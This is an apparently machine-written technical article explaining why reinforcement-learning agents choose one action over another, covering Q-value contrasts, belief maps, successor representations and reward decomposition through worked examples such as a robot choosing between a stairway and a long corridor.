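# Q-Value Contrasts as Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Choices, and What They Leave Unexplained

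## What a Q-value is and what comparing two of them tells you

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, control robots and time traffic lights. Many of these agents estimate how much reward will follow from each action available to them, and this estimate is called a Q-value. When someone asks why the agent took one action rather than another, a simple answer is that the first had the higher Q-value. This answer is often correct, but it leaves out most of what the person probably wanted to know. Since about 2018, researchers have developed various methods to explain the rest.

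### States, rewards and the Q-function

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a single number that may be negative. Chance can affect which state comes next, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

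The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third. The return depends partly on chance, so the agent uses the average, or expected, return. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

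Chris Watkins introduced the best-known way of learning these numbers, Q-learning, in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The agent starts with arbitrary values, often zeros, and after every step corrects the value of the action it has just taken:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, calculated as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves to correct this error. If the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces the learning rate suitably, the estimates converge on the Q-values of the best possible policy. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values, and convergence is no longer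 guaranteed. A greedy agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning can find optimal behaviour without modelling transition probabilities or expected rewards, according to Royal Holloway, Watkins's university. This makes it convenient, but it also makes its choices hard to explain. Suppose a corridor is five steps long with a reward of 10 at the end, all values start at zero, α = 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The first pass changes only the value of the last step, from 0 to 5. The second pass also raises the value of the step before it, to 2.25 (0.5 × 0.9 × 5). The value at the entrance does not change until the fifth pass. The agent then has an estimate of how much reward to expect from there, but no record of what the reward will be or which runs produced the estimate.

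### Why this rather than that

People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. They ask why P happened rather than Q. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and listed this first among the findings he thought most AI researchers had missed. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil (this Q is unrelated to Q-values). In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. But it doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either.

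Lipton stated the requirement as a "difference condition", under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must name something that helped to cause P and had no counterpart in the events behind Q's failure to happen. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, built a formal causal model on this condition and illustrated it with a program that labels a picture as a crow. Beak, feathers and wings all support the label, but they don't explain why the program chose crow rather than magpie, because a magpie has them too. The magpie's white colouring does help explain the choice. The foil, here the magpie, shows what the questioner already understands.

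Not all philosophers agree that the contrast adds anything to the question. Temple objected in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that the compound question demands far more. Explaining why a barn burned down and did not stay standing would require a complete account of the fire, including the oxygen, and an account of why barns mostly don't burn, which is more than anyone asking about the barn wants. Lipton's reply seems right for learned agents, because a complete account of one action would have to cover all of the agent's training.

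If someone asks why an agent with Q-values chose action a (the fact) rather than some alternative b (the foil), the obvious answer is the Q-value contrast, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

There is a good case for stopping at the Q-value contrast. A greedy agent selects its action by comparing Q-values, so it would have taken b if Q(s,b) had been the highest. The contrast therefore scores well on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what determines the agent's choice. Some rival methods are less faithful. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) observes that when researchers train a simpler model to imitate an agent, the resulting explanation is still of the imitation. It also warns against after-the-fact rationalisations in natural language that are plausible but not valid. A Q-value contrast needs neither a second model nor a language generator.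 It takes one subtraction, since the agent has already computed both numbers to act. It also loosely meets Lipton's condition, because having the top value is a cause of the chosen action and the foil lacked it.

### Two routes to a prize

A numerical example shows how little this can tell you. A robot stands at a junction between two one-way corridors. The discount factor is 0.9. The lower corridor is long and safe, and the robot receives a reward of 10 on the fifth step. In the upper corridor, it can receive the same reward on the third step, but the second step is a flight of stairs where it has a 20% chance of falling. A fall gives a reward of −10 and ends the run.

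Q(down) = 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561

Q(up) = 0.8 × 0.9² × 10 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.48 − 1.8 = 4.68

A greedy robot goes down, and the contrast is 6.561 − 4.68 = 1.881. A visitor who asks why the robot went the long way round learns that this route is worth 1.881 more on average, but not that there are stairs.

A second building has no stairs, and the prize at the end of its upper corridor is only about 5.78. The robot collects it on the third step without risk, so Q(up) = 0.81 × 5.78, which is again 4.68. The lower corridor is unchanged. Both Q-values, the contrast and the choice are the same as in the first building, but the reason for the choice is different. In the first building, a handrail that cut the risk of falling below 9% would make the robot choose the short upper corridor. In the second, the prize there would have to be worth more than 8.1. The contrast of 1.881 doesn't show which change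 is needed.

The average also hides how much the returns vary. In the second building the upper corridor returns 4.68 every time, but in the first no single trip does. Four trips in five return 8.1, which beats the lower corridor, and the fifth returns −9. The foil would therefore usually have turned out better than what the robot did. The lower corridor has the higher Q-value only because the occasional fall lowers the upper corridor's average so much. Miller reports in his 2017 survey that statistical generalisations leave people unsatisfied unless a causal explanation accompanies them, which gives some reason to expect that these averages would too. That research was about people explaining things to one another, so applying it to expected returns is a guess, though a fair one.

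Looking at more Q-values than the two at the junction cannot, in general, recover the missing reason. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even if we know the transition probabilities and the Q-value of every state and action, we can determine the rewards only up to S′-redistribution. This means that reward can be moved among the possible next states as long as the average for each state and action stays the same.

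On the stairs, the average reward on the second step is −2, a fifth of the −10 penalty for falling. Suppose the owner removes that penalty and charges every climber a toll of 2 instead, so that a fall only ends the run. The average is still −2, Q(up) is still 6.48 − 1.8, and every other Q-value is unchanged too. Skalse and colleagues also show that if a quantity cannot distinguish two reward functions, nothing computed from it can either. So no chart or ranking made from the Q-values alone can show whether the robot is avoiding a fall or a toll. (The proof assumes that rewards may depend on where the agent lands, as they do on the stairs.) This is one reason designers who want to split a value by type of reward keep the types separate from the start of training.

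### What exactly the difference measures

Q(s,b) fixes only the first action. The agent takes the foil b once, then follows its ordinary policy from the next state. The contrast is therefore a narrower claim than "the lower route is better than the upper route".

In the first building the corridors are one-way, so one step up commits the robot to the stairs and the distinction makes no difference. Suppose instead that the robot can turn round at the foot of the stairs. Climbing from there is worth −2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.2, while going back to the junction and then down is worth 0.9 × 6.561 = 5.905. A greedy robot therefore turns back, and Q(up) becomes 0.9 × 5.905 = 5.314. The contrast shrinks to 1.247, which is the value lost by wasting two steps. The danger of the stairs no longer contributes, because the robot never climbs them in this calculation. A visitor who asked about the upper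 route would get a figure for a short detour instead. Comparing the routes themselves requires the value of a policy that continues up the stairs, which is the earlier 4.68, and an ordinary Q-learner does not store that value.

The size of the contrast also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every return and so every Q-value. At the junction, the Q-values become 13.122 and 9.36, and the contrast rises from 1.881 to 3.762, but the greedy robot still goes down. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that scaling the rewards by a positive constant never affects which policies are optimal. A contrast of 1.881 can therefore be called large or small only in comparison with a reward the questioner knows. Here it is about 19% of the main prize on immediate delivery, and doubling the rewards leaves that percentage unchanged.

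This holds for greedy agents. Some agents instead choose at random, with probabilities that rise with the Q-value. Under the Boltzmann rule, one of the policies that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the odds of choosing a over b are the exponential of β times the contrast, where the constant β sets how sharply the agent prefers higher values. The scale of the rewards therefore affects how an agent following this rule behaves. With β = 1, the robot goes down about 87% of the time, and doubling the rewards raises this to about 98%.

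A different alteration leaves the contrast exactly where it was. Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, for instance for getting closer to the goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form in which this is safe. Choose any function Φ of the state alone, the potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the quantity

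γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with Φ equal to zero in states where a run ends. Designers still rely on the result: *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its guarantee from it and states the same condition on final states.

The reason the contrast survives takes only a few lines. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added rewards, with their discounts, sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

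The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third bracket, and so on down the path. After n steps only −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. The last piece disappears, either because the run has ended in a state with zero potential or because γⁿ shrinks towards zero on an endless run with bounded potentials. So every return that starts from s drops by the same amount Φ(s), whichever action comes first and whichever policy follows:

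Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Q′(s,a) − Q′(s,b) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

If the foot of the stairs has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of zero, the first step up from the junction gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The second step loses 5, which is 4.5 after one step of discounting. The gain and loss cancel, so shaping by differences in potential leaves the robot's choice unchanged. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the shaping as subtracting in the next transition the potential it has just added. A plain bonus of 5 for reaching the foot of the stairs also depends only on the state, but it is never subtracted, so it would raise Q(up) to 9.68 and send the robot up the stairs.

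Shaping changes the individual Q-values but not the difference between them. A potential of 3 at the junction lowers 6.561 and 4.68 to 3.561 and 1.68. The difference is still 1.881, but the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.1, so a claim that the lower route is "40% better" depends on the choice of potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner whose starting Q-values include the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. The two learners hold different Q-values in every state where the potential is not zero, but their contrasts always agree. The difference is therefore a sounder basis for explanation than either Q-value alone, although a visitor cannot tell from it whether the designer's hints affected what the robot learned.

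### When something else picks the action

All of this assumes that the agent selects actions directly from Q-values, which an actor-critic agent does not do. It selects them using only the output of the actor, a learned component that maps the state to action probabilities. A second learned component, the critic, estimates values, and training uses those estimates to make the actor favour actions that turned out better than expected. If the critic's estimates are inaccurate, or training has not yet adjusted the actor to match them, the critic's value for "up" may be higher than its value for "down" while the agent goes down, so the contrast misidentifies the action the agent prefers.

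The critic's estimates helped to form the actor during training, but they did not select this action, even if the actor and critic agree on it. Miller's 2017 survey distinguishes a justification, which gives grounds for thinking a decision good, from an explanation of the process that produced it. For an actor-critic agent, the critic's contrast is a justification. It is often unavailable, because many critics estimate only the value of the state, averaged over what the policy would do, and have no estimate for the foil. Q-learners that occasionally explore by acting at random have a milder form of the problem, because the Q-values do not determine the action on those steps.

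### Four questions to put to an explanation

The visitor can ask four separate questions about the robot at the junction, and the same four apply to any agent and any method of explaining it.

1. Which action ranks higher? For a greedy agent the contrast settles this completely.
2. What expected outcomes make up the value? At the junction these are a prize sooner or later and, on one route, a fall. The contrast adds them into a single figure.
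3. What experience produced the estimate? The robot may have climbed the stairs ten times in training or ten thousand times, and its 4.68 would look the same.
4. What in the present state does the value depend on? The robot might have gone up had there been a handrail, or had the prize been in a different place.

Answering one of these questions may not help answer another. A visitor who knows about the 20% risk still doesn't know which training runs the estimate came from. Milani and colleagues make a similar point about existing tools when they propose combining charts that split Q-values by reward type with methods that trace influential training examples, so that people could see which experiences affect each part of a value.

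The question about the present state also covers what Miller's 2021 paper calls a bi-factual question: why P this time but Q last time? If the robot climbed the stairs yesterday and avoids them today, two contrasts of opposite sign confirm that its preference has changed, but they do not identify what in the situation changed it.

A minority of work in explainable reinforcement learning explains single choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2026) sorts more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, by what they try to explain. Saulières counts 176 works on an agent's policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions. He divides the work on single actions into two groups. In the first, 54 works try to identify the features of the current state that led to the choice, mostly by highlighting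 parts of an image; only five of them construct an altered state in which the agent would act differently. Another 31 describe the outcomes the agent can expect. Some of these split the value by type of reward, as eight of the ten works that explain through reward do, and others display rollouts, which are simulated runs of the policy from a chosen first action.

Many explanation methods have been proposed, but fewer have been tested to see whether they help people. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 tested their method in a user study, and the same number compared it with another method of explanation.

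## Different futures with the same value: belief maps in blackjack and Taxi

A visitor at the junction who knows that down is worth 6.561 and up is worth 4.68 still doesn't know what the robot expects to happen on either route. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that no general method can recover these expectations from a Q-learner after training, so the agent has to record them while it learns. It records them in a belief map, a learned table of the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each state-action pair after a given choice. "Belief" here means only these learned numbers.

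### Two first moves worth 2

The argument rests on a small example, a chain of three states in which both first actions have a Q-value of 2. An agent could settle on either action, and the two actions lead to different futures. Because their Q-values are equal, we can't work out from Q-values alone which future a particular agent is heading for.

The robot's second building, the one without stairs, can produce the same situation. If the prize in the upper corridor is worth 8.1, going up is worth 0.81 × 8.1 = 6.561, the same as going down. One robot might always go up and another always go down, even though their Q-values are identical. Skalse and colleagues' result concerned uncertainty about the rewards when the transitions are known, but here we can know both completely and still not know which path the robot takes.

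One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), read its theorem as one counterexample, which shows only that recovery after training sometimes fails. The reviewer seems right, because if each state has a single best action, the Q-values determine a greedy agent's policy, and anyone with a simulator can run that policy and see where it goes. In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues had already explained actions by simulating the likely future.

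Someone who knows the transition probabilities does not even need to run anything. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the formula. If T is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix, the expected discounted visits from every state to every other are

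M = (I − γT)⁻¹

A simulation can also follow the agent's route when actions tie. The program must break the tie somehow, perhaps by taking the first action on its list, and the simulation can include the same rule. The theorem therefore applies to someone who has only the Q-values.

### What the robot learned and what would happen

Simulation shows what would happen in the simulator. It doesn't show what the agent had learned to expect, and the two can differ.

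Suppose that after the robot finishes training in the first building, the owner fits a handrail that cuts the risk of falling from 20% to 5%. Going up is now worth 0.95 × 8.1 − 0.05 × 9 = 7.245, more than the 6.561 for going down. The robot has not climbed the stairs since, so its stored value for going up is still 4.68 and it still goes down. Simulated climbs with the handrail in place would show that this choice is a mistake but would not explain it. A record of the robot's expectations would show that it goes down because it still expects to fall one time in five.

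Russek and colleagues simulated a similar failure in a maze, as part of a study of how brains might plan. Their agent learned how often it could expect to visit each square in future and computed its values from those expectations. The researchers then blocked a passage and placed the agent beside the barrier until it learned that the way was closed. This changed only the expectations for the square next to the barrier. Those for squares further back still included the blocked route, so when the agent returned to the start, it headed for the barrier instead of taking the detour. Although these expectations were wrong about the maze, they correctly explained the agent's behavior.

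This possible mismatch is the best reason to prefer a belief map to a simulation, and the reviewers thought the paper had not given it enough attention. One wrote that without the mismatch they could not see what the method adds to simulating the agent forward, which they called "a pretty easy thing to do". Yau and colleagues replied with an example in which the agent's expectations differ from the real environment. The reviewer accepted that such cases can be engineered but wanted evidence that they matter in realistic settings. The NeurIPS meta-review called the mismatch a major assumption and also asked for experiments showing that it holds in the real world.

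### Learning the map beside the values

The belief map for taking action a in state s, written H(s,a), is a whole table, with one entry for every state and action the agent might later reach. Yau and colleagues update it at the same moment as the Q-value, from the same step of experience. If a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state s′, the two updates are

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a*) − Q(s,a) ]

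H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a*) − H(s,a) ]

The first line is ordinary Q-learning, since Q(s′,a*) is the maximum over the next actions. In the second, 1(s,a) is a table with a 1 in the entry for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. The map's update adds this single visit in place of the reward just received. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the map as a plug-in for methods that learn values, because it is trained by the same procedure.

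The map and the Q-value are consistent if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

Σ H(s,a)[x,u] × R(x,u) = Q(s,a)

The sum runs over every state x and action u, and R(x,u) is the reward for taking u in x. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this holds throughout training. Both tables start at zero, so both sides are zero. If the condition holds before an update, we can multiply every term of the map's update by the rewards and add up. The single visit in 1(s,a) becomes the reward r, the map H(s′,a*) becomes Q(s′,a*), and H(s,a) becomes Q(s,a). This gives the Q-learning update, so the condition still holds afterwards.

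The five-step corridor from the introduction to Q-learning is a numerical example of this. The learning rate was 0.5, and after one pass the last step had a value of 5. Its map then holds 0.5 of a visit to the rewarded step, and multiplying by the reward of 10 gives the same 5. After the second pass, the map for the step before it holds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 of a visit, which gives the 2.25 that Q-learning reached. At each step, the map entry and the Q-value are both well below their final values, by the same proportion.

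The zeros at the start matter. If the Q-values start at 5 to encourage exploration while the maps start at zero, the two disagree from the first step. Calling the gap D(s,a), each update changes it to

(1 − α) D(s,a) + αγ D(s′,a*)

The gap shrinks as the agent keeps revisiting every state and action, but an action it never tries keeps the full gap of 5. The gap also affects designers who initialize Q-values with a shaping potential.

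A belief map can also be consistent with the Q-value and still be wrong. The robot's value for going up is 4.68, and a false map with 0.468 visits to the prize and no falls would pass the test, since 0.468 × 10 = 4.68. The learned belief map deserves more trust than the test alone would justify, because it is learned from the same steps as the Q-value, with the same learning rate and the same choice of next action.

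### The two routes as visits

If we count each visit at the step where its reward arrives, a fully trained map for going up in the first building has 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 discounted visits to the prize and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the fall. Multiplying by the rewards gives 6.48 − 1.8 = 4.68. The map needs separate entries for the prize and the fall because the proof assumes that the state and action determine the reward, and on the stairs the reward also depends on chance.

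The map for going down has 0.6561 visits to the prize and none to a fall. Of the 1.881 contrast, 0.081 comes from the lower route's extra 0.0081 visits to the prize, and 1.8 comes from avoiding the fall. In the second building, which has a smaller prize and no stairs, the map for going up has 0.81 visits to a prize worth 5.78. The two buildings gave the same Q-values and the same contrast, but their maps are clearly different.

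The robot would go down even without the penalty for falling, because going up would then be worth 6.48, still less than the 6.561 for going down. A fall also keeps the robot from reaching the prize. The map shows this loss as fewer visits to the prize, 0.648 where a safe climb would give 0.81, rather than as a fall. Splitting the contrast by place shows where the rewards differ, but we still have to recalculate to find out which change would alter the choice.

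Without the table of rewards, a visitor can't tell from the map whether the robot is avoiding a fall or a toll, because replacing the −10 penalty with a toll of 2 for every climber doesn't change the expected visits. A visitor who also sees the rewards can tell the cases apart, because 0.18 falls at −10 and 0.9 climbs at −2 are different entries, although both total −1.8.

The map is even more informative when the robot can turn round at the foot of the stairs. In that case, the value of going up was 5.314, and the map shows 0.5314 visits to the prize in the lower corridor and none to the stairs. A visitor can see that the value comes from a short detour, not from the upper route they had asked about.

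The belief map does not show when an event is expected to happen. An entry of 0.648 could mean an 80% chance on the third step or a 72% chance on the second. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) criticise belief maps for this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. The map also averages over separate runs, so it lists both a prize and a fall without showing that no single run can include both.

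### Blackjack, Taxi and Cartpole

Yau and colleagues tried the method on three standard test problems from OpenAI Gym, a library of environments for training agents. In blackjack the agent sees its own total, whether it holds an ace it can count as 11, and one of the dealer's cards. It then asks for another card (hits) or stops (sticks).

They compared a well-trained agent with an undertrained one. A blackjack example shows how the two agents' maps can differ. A player has 13 with no ace, and can hit once and then stick. Eight of the thirteen card ranks bring the total to between 14 and 21, and the other five take it over 21 and lose the game. A well-trained agent's map should have close to 1/13, or 0.077, visits to each of the eight totals. If an undertrained agent had hit only four times from this position, drawing a two, a seven and two kings, and averaged its experience, its map would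 have 0.25 visits to 15, 0.25 to 20 and none to the other six totals. Its estimated chance of losing would be 50%, when the true chance is about 38%.

The gaps in that map suggest that the agent has had little experience, which the Q-value doesn't indicate. But the map doesn't show how many hands it is based on, so four hits and four hundred hits with the same proportions of outcomes would produce the same averages.

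In Taxi the agent drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four marked places. It loses a point for every step, so routes of equal length are often equally good, and ties like the one in the three-state chain arise naturally. One of Yau and colleagues' examples has two equally good routes. A Q-value can't identify the agent's expected route, but a belief map can, because it marks the squares along the way. If the agent switches between tied routes during training, the map may contain some of both, because it is a running average.

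They also use Taxi for a contrastive explanation, comparing the map of the chosen action with that of a foil that leaves the car stuck where it is. The Q-values are close because the foil applies only to the first step. The agent wastes one move and then follows its usual route from the same square, with every later visit discounted once more. The maps show this, whereas the Q-values alone might suggest that the foil is nearly as good a route.

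Cartpole is harder to interpret. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced, and it observes four continuous measurements, including the pole's angle. A table of visits requires dividing these measurements into intervals. If the belief map disagreed with a simulation of the agent, it would be hard to tell whether the agent expected something that will not happen, which is the mismatch the method is meant to reveal, or the map was wrong. The map could be wrong because the intervals group together states that lead to different futures, and because a neural network blurs its predictions across similar states. One reviewer noticed that the maps from the neural-network agent were fuzzier and asked whether they showed anything beyond an agent doing something reasonable. The same reviewer could not find in the Taxi figure the bias that the paper attributes to that agent.

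These examples illustrate the maps more than they test them. Another reviewer suggested testing them properly by building an agent whose intentions are known in advance and checking whether its maps match. A third pointed out that Yau and colleagues had not compared the maps with earlier methods or shown that they help their intended users.

### Nine million entries

Each state-action pair has its own belief map, and each map has an entry for every state-action pair, so the storage required grows with the square of the number of pairs. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so a Q-learner stores 3,000 values, while the full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000, or nine million, entries. A slightly larger city would make a table of this kind impractical, and an agent that plays from screen images could not have one at all.

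Neural networks can replace the tables, as they do for Q-values, but the maps are then no longer guaranteed to be consistent with the Q-values. The proof relies on each update changing one entry by a known amount, together with the matching entry in the other table. Changing a network's weights affects its predictions for many states, and the errors of the value network and the map network need not match. A user can still multiply the predicted visits by the rewards and compare the total with the Q-value. A large gap would show that the map has failed, but a small gap would not prove the map correct, as the false map for the stairs showed.

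Four years after the original paper, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* that nobody had shown this kind of method to work in complex environments, where people most need explanations.

Another practical limit is that the information must be collected during training, which rules out agents already trained and deployed. This limit is less absolute than Yau and colleagues suggest, because Ruggeri and colleagues learn the expected outcomes of a finished policy without access to its internals. But a predictor trained afterwards learns what now follows from the agent's actions. If the owner has fitted the handrail by then, the predictor will predict few falls and won't recover the robot's earlier expectation of falling.

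### The successor representation

The table is much older than this explanatory use. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by the states that tend to follow it. His aim was to improve learning. Two states with similar successors should have similar values, so experience of one should inform the estimate for the other.

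Its entries are expected discounted visits, as in a belief map, and Russek and colleagues' update for it has the same form as the one above. Dayan's version starts from a state. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses one that starts from a state and an action, and computes the Q-value by multiplying visits by rewards and summing the results. Yau and colleagues' map also keeps the later actions separate, and it follows the greedy choice at each next state. Their contribution is therefore the proposal to show the table to people and the proof that it stays consistent with Q-learning, more than the table itself.

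The older literature shows that, because the visits are separate from the rewards, anyone can change a reward and recalculate the value without retraining, as with the zero penalty on the stairs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that the policy must stay fixed. This condition causes no problem at the junction, because the corridors are one-way and the robot has no later choices. In Taxi, however, a different reward could change the route, and the old visits would no longer apply.

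To scale up, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* follows the literature's common approach of predicting learned features instead of visits to individual states. This makes the computation manageable but the predictions harder to interpret, because a person can understand "0.18 visits to the fall" but would get little from the expected total of feature 37.

### Learning only what differs

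A belief map's predictions are often mostly the same for the fact and the foil. A taxi that goes round either side of a block still collects the same passenger and delivers them to the same place. Predictive models can learn mostly this shared content. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) warns that a model trained to predict the future can have a low error while responding only weakly to changes of action. Such a model would do little to explain why the agent chose one action over another.

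Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, propose to learn only the difference. They take the expected visits after each action and subtract the average over all the actions:

K(s,a) = M(s,a) − average of M(s,b) over all actions b

At the junction, if we count the prize as the same event on both routes, the two routes average 0.65205 visits to the prize and 0.09 to the fall. Relative to this average, going down has +0.00405 for the prize and −0.09 for the fall, and going up has the same figures with the signs reversed. Multiplying by the rewards and summing gives +0.9405 for down and −0.9405 for up, so the contrast is still 1.881, but everything common to the two routes has been removed. Chen and colleagues prove that, in its exact form, this is the least information that determines every comparison between actions for every bounded reward. It is also close to Lipton's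 requirement that an explanation cite a difference between the fact and the foil.

The model's training data come from copying a simulator and running each candidate action from the same state, with the same random events and later actions. Subtracting one run's result from another's removes any noise they share. If the noise were independent, the difference would have twice the noise variance of a single run.

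They tested this on four simulated machines, mixing a 64-number random process that no action could affect into all of the model's observations. The model had to pick the best of three or five first actions for rewards not used in training. The table gives the share of correct picks. The world model predicts observations one step at a time, the successor features are the feature-based version of Dayan's idea, and the direct value predictor is trained on examples of rewards.

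| Machine | Chance | Chen and colleagues' model | Successor features | World model | Direct value predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 99.98% | 42.4% | 25.2% | 99.0% |
| Reacher (an arm) | 20% | 95.5% | 34.6% | 26.0% | 85.3% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 64.1% | 37.1% | 26.9% | 61.2% |
| Walker | 20% | 31.3% | 27.2% | 29.9% | 26.7% |

On the first two machines, the gain over predicting whole futures is very large, partly because the test contains a lot of shared noise, which the method removes. Every method did badly on Walker, whose movements are the most complex, and Chen and colleagues treat the result as a negative one. The direct value predictor nearly matches this method on Cartpole and Cheetah, so someone who only wants the right action may not need the differences.

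Chen and colleagues built their model to choose actions, and using it to explain those choices would take more work. Their simulated machines act at random after the first action, so the learned differences do not describe what a trained agent would do next. Training also needs a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly, which a physical robot or a fixed set of records can't do. The subtraction also removes anything the actions have in common, even when it matters. If both corridors had a flight of stairs with the same risk of falling at the same step, the risks would cancel, and a visitor comparing the routes would see no sign of danger on either.

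## Splitting the value by type of reward: Cliffworld, Lunar Lander and a strategy game

A belief map gives more detail than most people want to read about a single choice. The explanation can be shorter when the rewards come in a few named kinds, as they do in most games. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) give the example of a racing agent that may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid the penalty for hitting an obstacle. Its Q-values fit both reasons. The researchers argue that raw Q-values give no insight into what counts for and against an action, even though the designer often knows the possible factors in advance. OpenAI's reward for agents playing the video game Dota 2, for instance, added up more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth, and an ordinary learner would receive only the total.

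Reward decomposition keeps the types apart. The environment reports each type of reward separately, and the agent learns a Q-value for each one. If c stands for a type,

R(s,a) = Σ Rc(s,a)

Q(s,a) = Σ Qc(s,a)

where both sums run over all the types. The second line holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, as long as every Qc describes the same policy. The agent still takes the action with the highest total, so splitting the reward need not change what it does.

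### Reasons for and against

A reward difference explanation subtracts the foil's value from the chosen action's value, one type at a time:

Δc = Qc(s,a) − Qc(s,b)

A positive difference is a reason for taking a, and a negative one is a reason for taking b. The differences add up to the Q-value contrast. On a chart, each type of reward has one bar, pointing up or down.

Ten types of reward produce ten bars, and many of them may hardly matter. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list in three steps. Suppose there are five types and the differences are +6, +4, +1, −7 and −1. They add up to +3, so the agent takes action a.

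1. Add up everything that favours the foil. Here 7 + 1 = 8, which is the disadvantage of a.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than the disadvantage. No single one exceeds 8, but +6 and +4 make 10, so the sufficient reasons are {+6, +4}.
3. Find the smallest set of negative differences that makes all of those reasons necessary. Without the +4, the sufficient reasons would come to only 6. The −7 is larger than that by itself, so the critical drawback is {−7}.

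Two advantages of a together outweigh all its drawbacks, and both are needed because one drawback is large. The explanation leaves out the +1 and the −1.

*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) introduced the reward difference explanation and the set of sufficient reasons, and the 2019 paper added the critical drawbacks. In the earlier paper, an agent crosses a grid collecting fruit, and random lightning can kill it. Each fruit has its own reward type and so does the lightning, which makes nine in total. In one position the agent moved right rather than up. The drawbacks of moving right totalled 0.20, and the advantages from three of the fruits, totalling 0.22, were enough to outweigh them. When Erwig and colleagues compared every pair of actions under the best policy, a single reward type was sufficient in the vast majority of cases,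 which is encouraging, though the result comes from one small grid.

The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation goes back to Khan, Poupart and Black, who worked in 2009 on planning problems with fully known rules. They explained why the best action beats every alternative at once, which can take many more reasons than a comparison with one foil. They also split the value by state, which produces too many parts in all but small problems. This split is close to what a belief map gives when each visit is multiplied by its reward. Khan, Poupart and Black assumed the worst possible value for every reason they left out. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the drawbacks that the agent actually predicts, reasoning that its preferences depend on those predictions.

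### Falls, tolls and gophers

The contrast was 1.881 in favour of going down in both of the robot's buildings. If the designer treats the prize and the stairs as separate types of reward, the contrasts for each type differ between the buildings.

| Building | Prize | Stairs | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs with a 20% risk of falling | +0.081 | +1.8 | +1.881 |
| No stairs, smaller prize above | +1.881 | 0 | +1.881 |

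Two bars now tell the visitor what took a whole table of visits before. In the first building both differences are positive, so nothing speaks for going up. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that the minimal sufficient explanation is then empty, which means that the chosen action is better in every respect. (Their formula, read strictly, would still return the stairs, because it asks for a sum greater than zero.)

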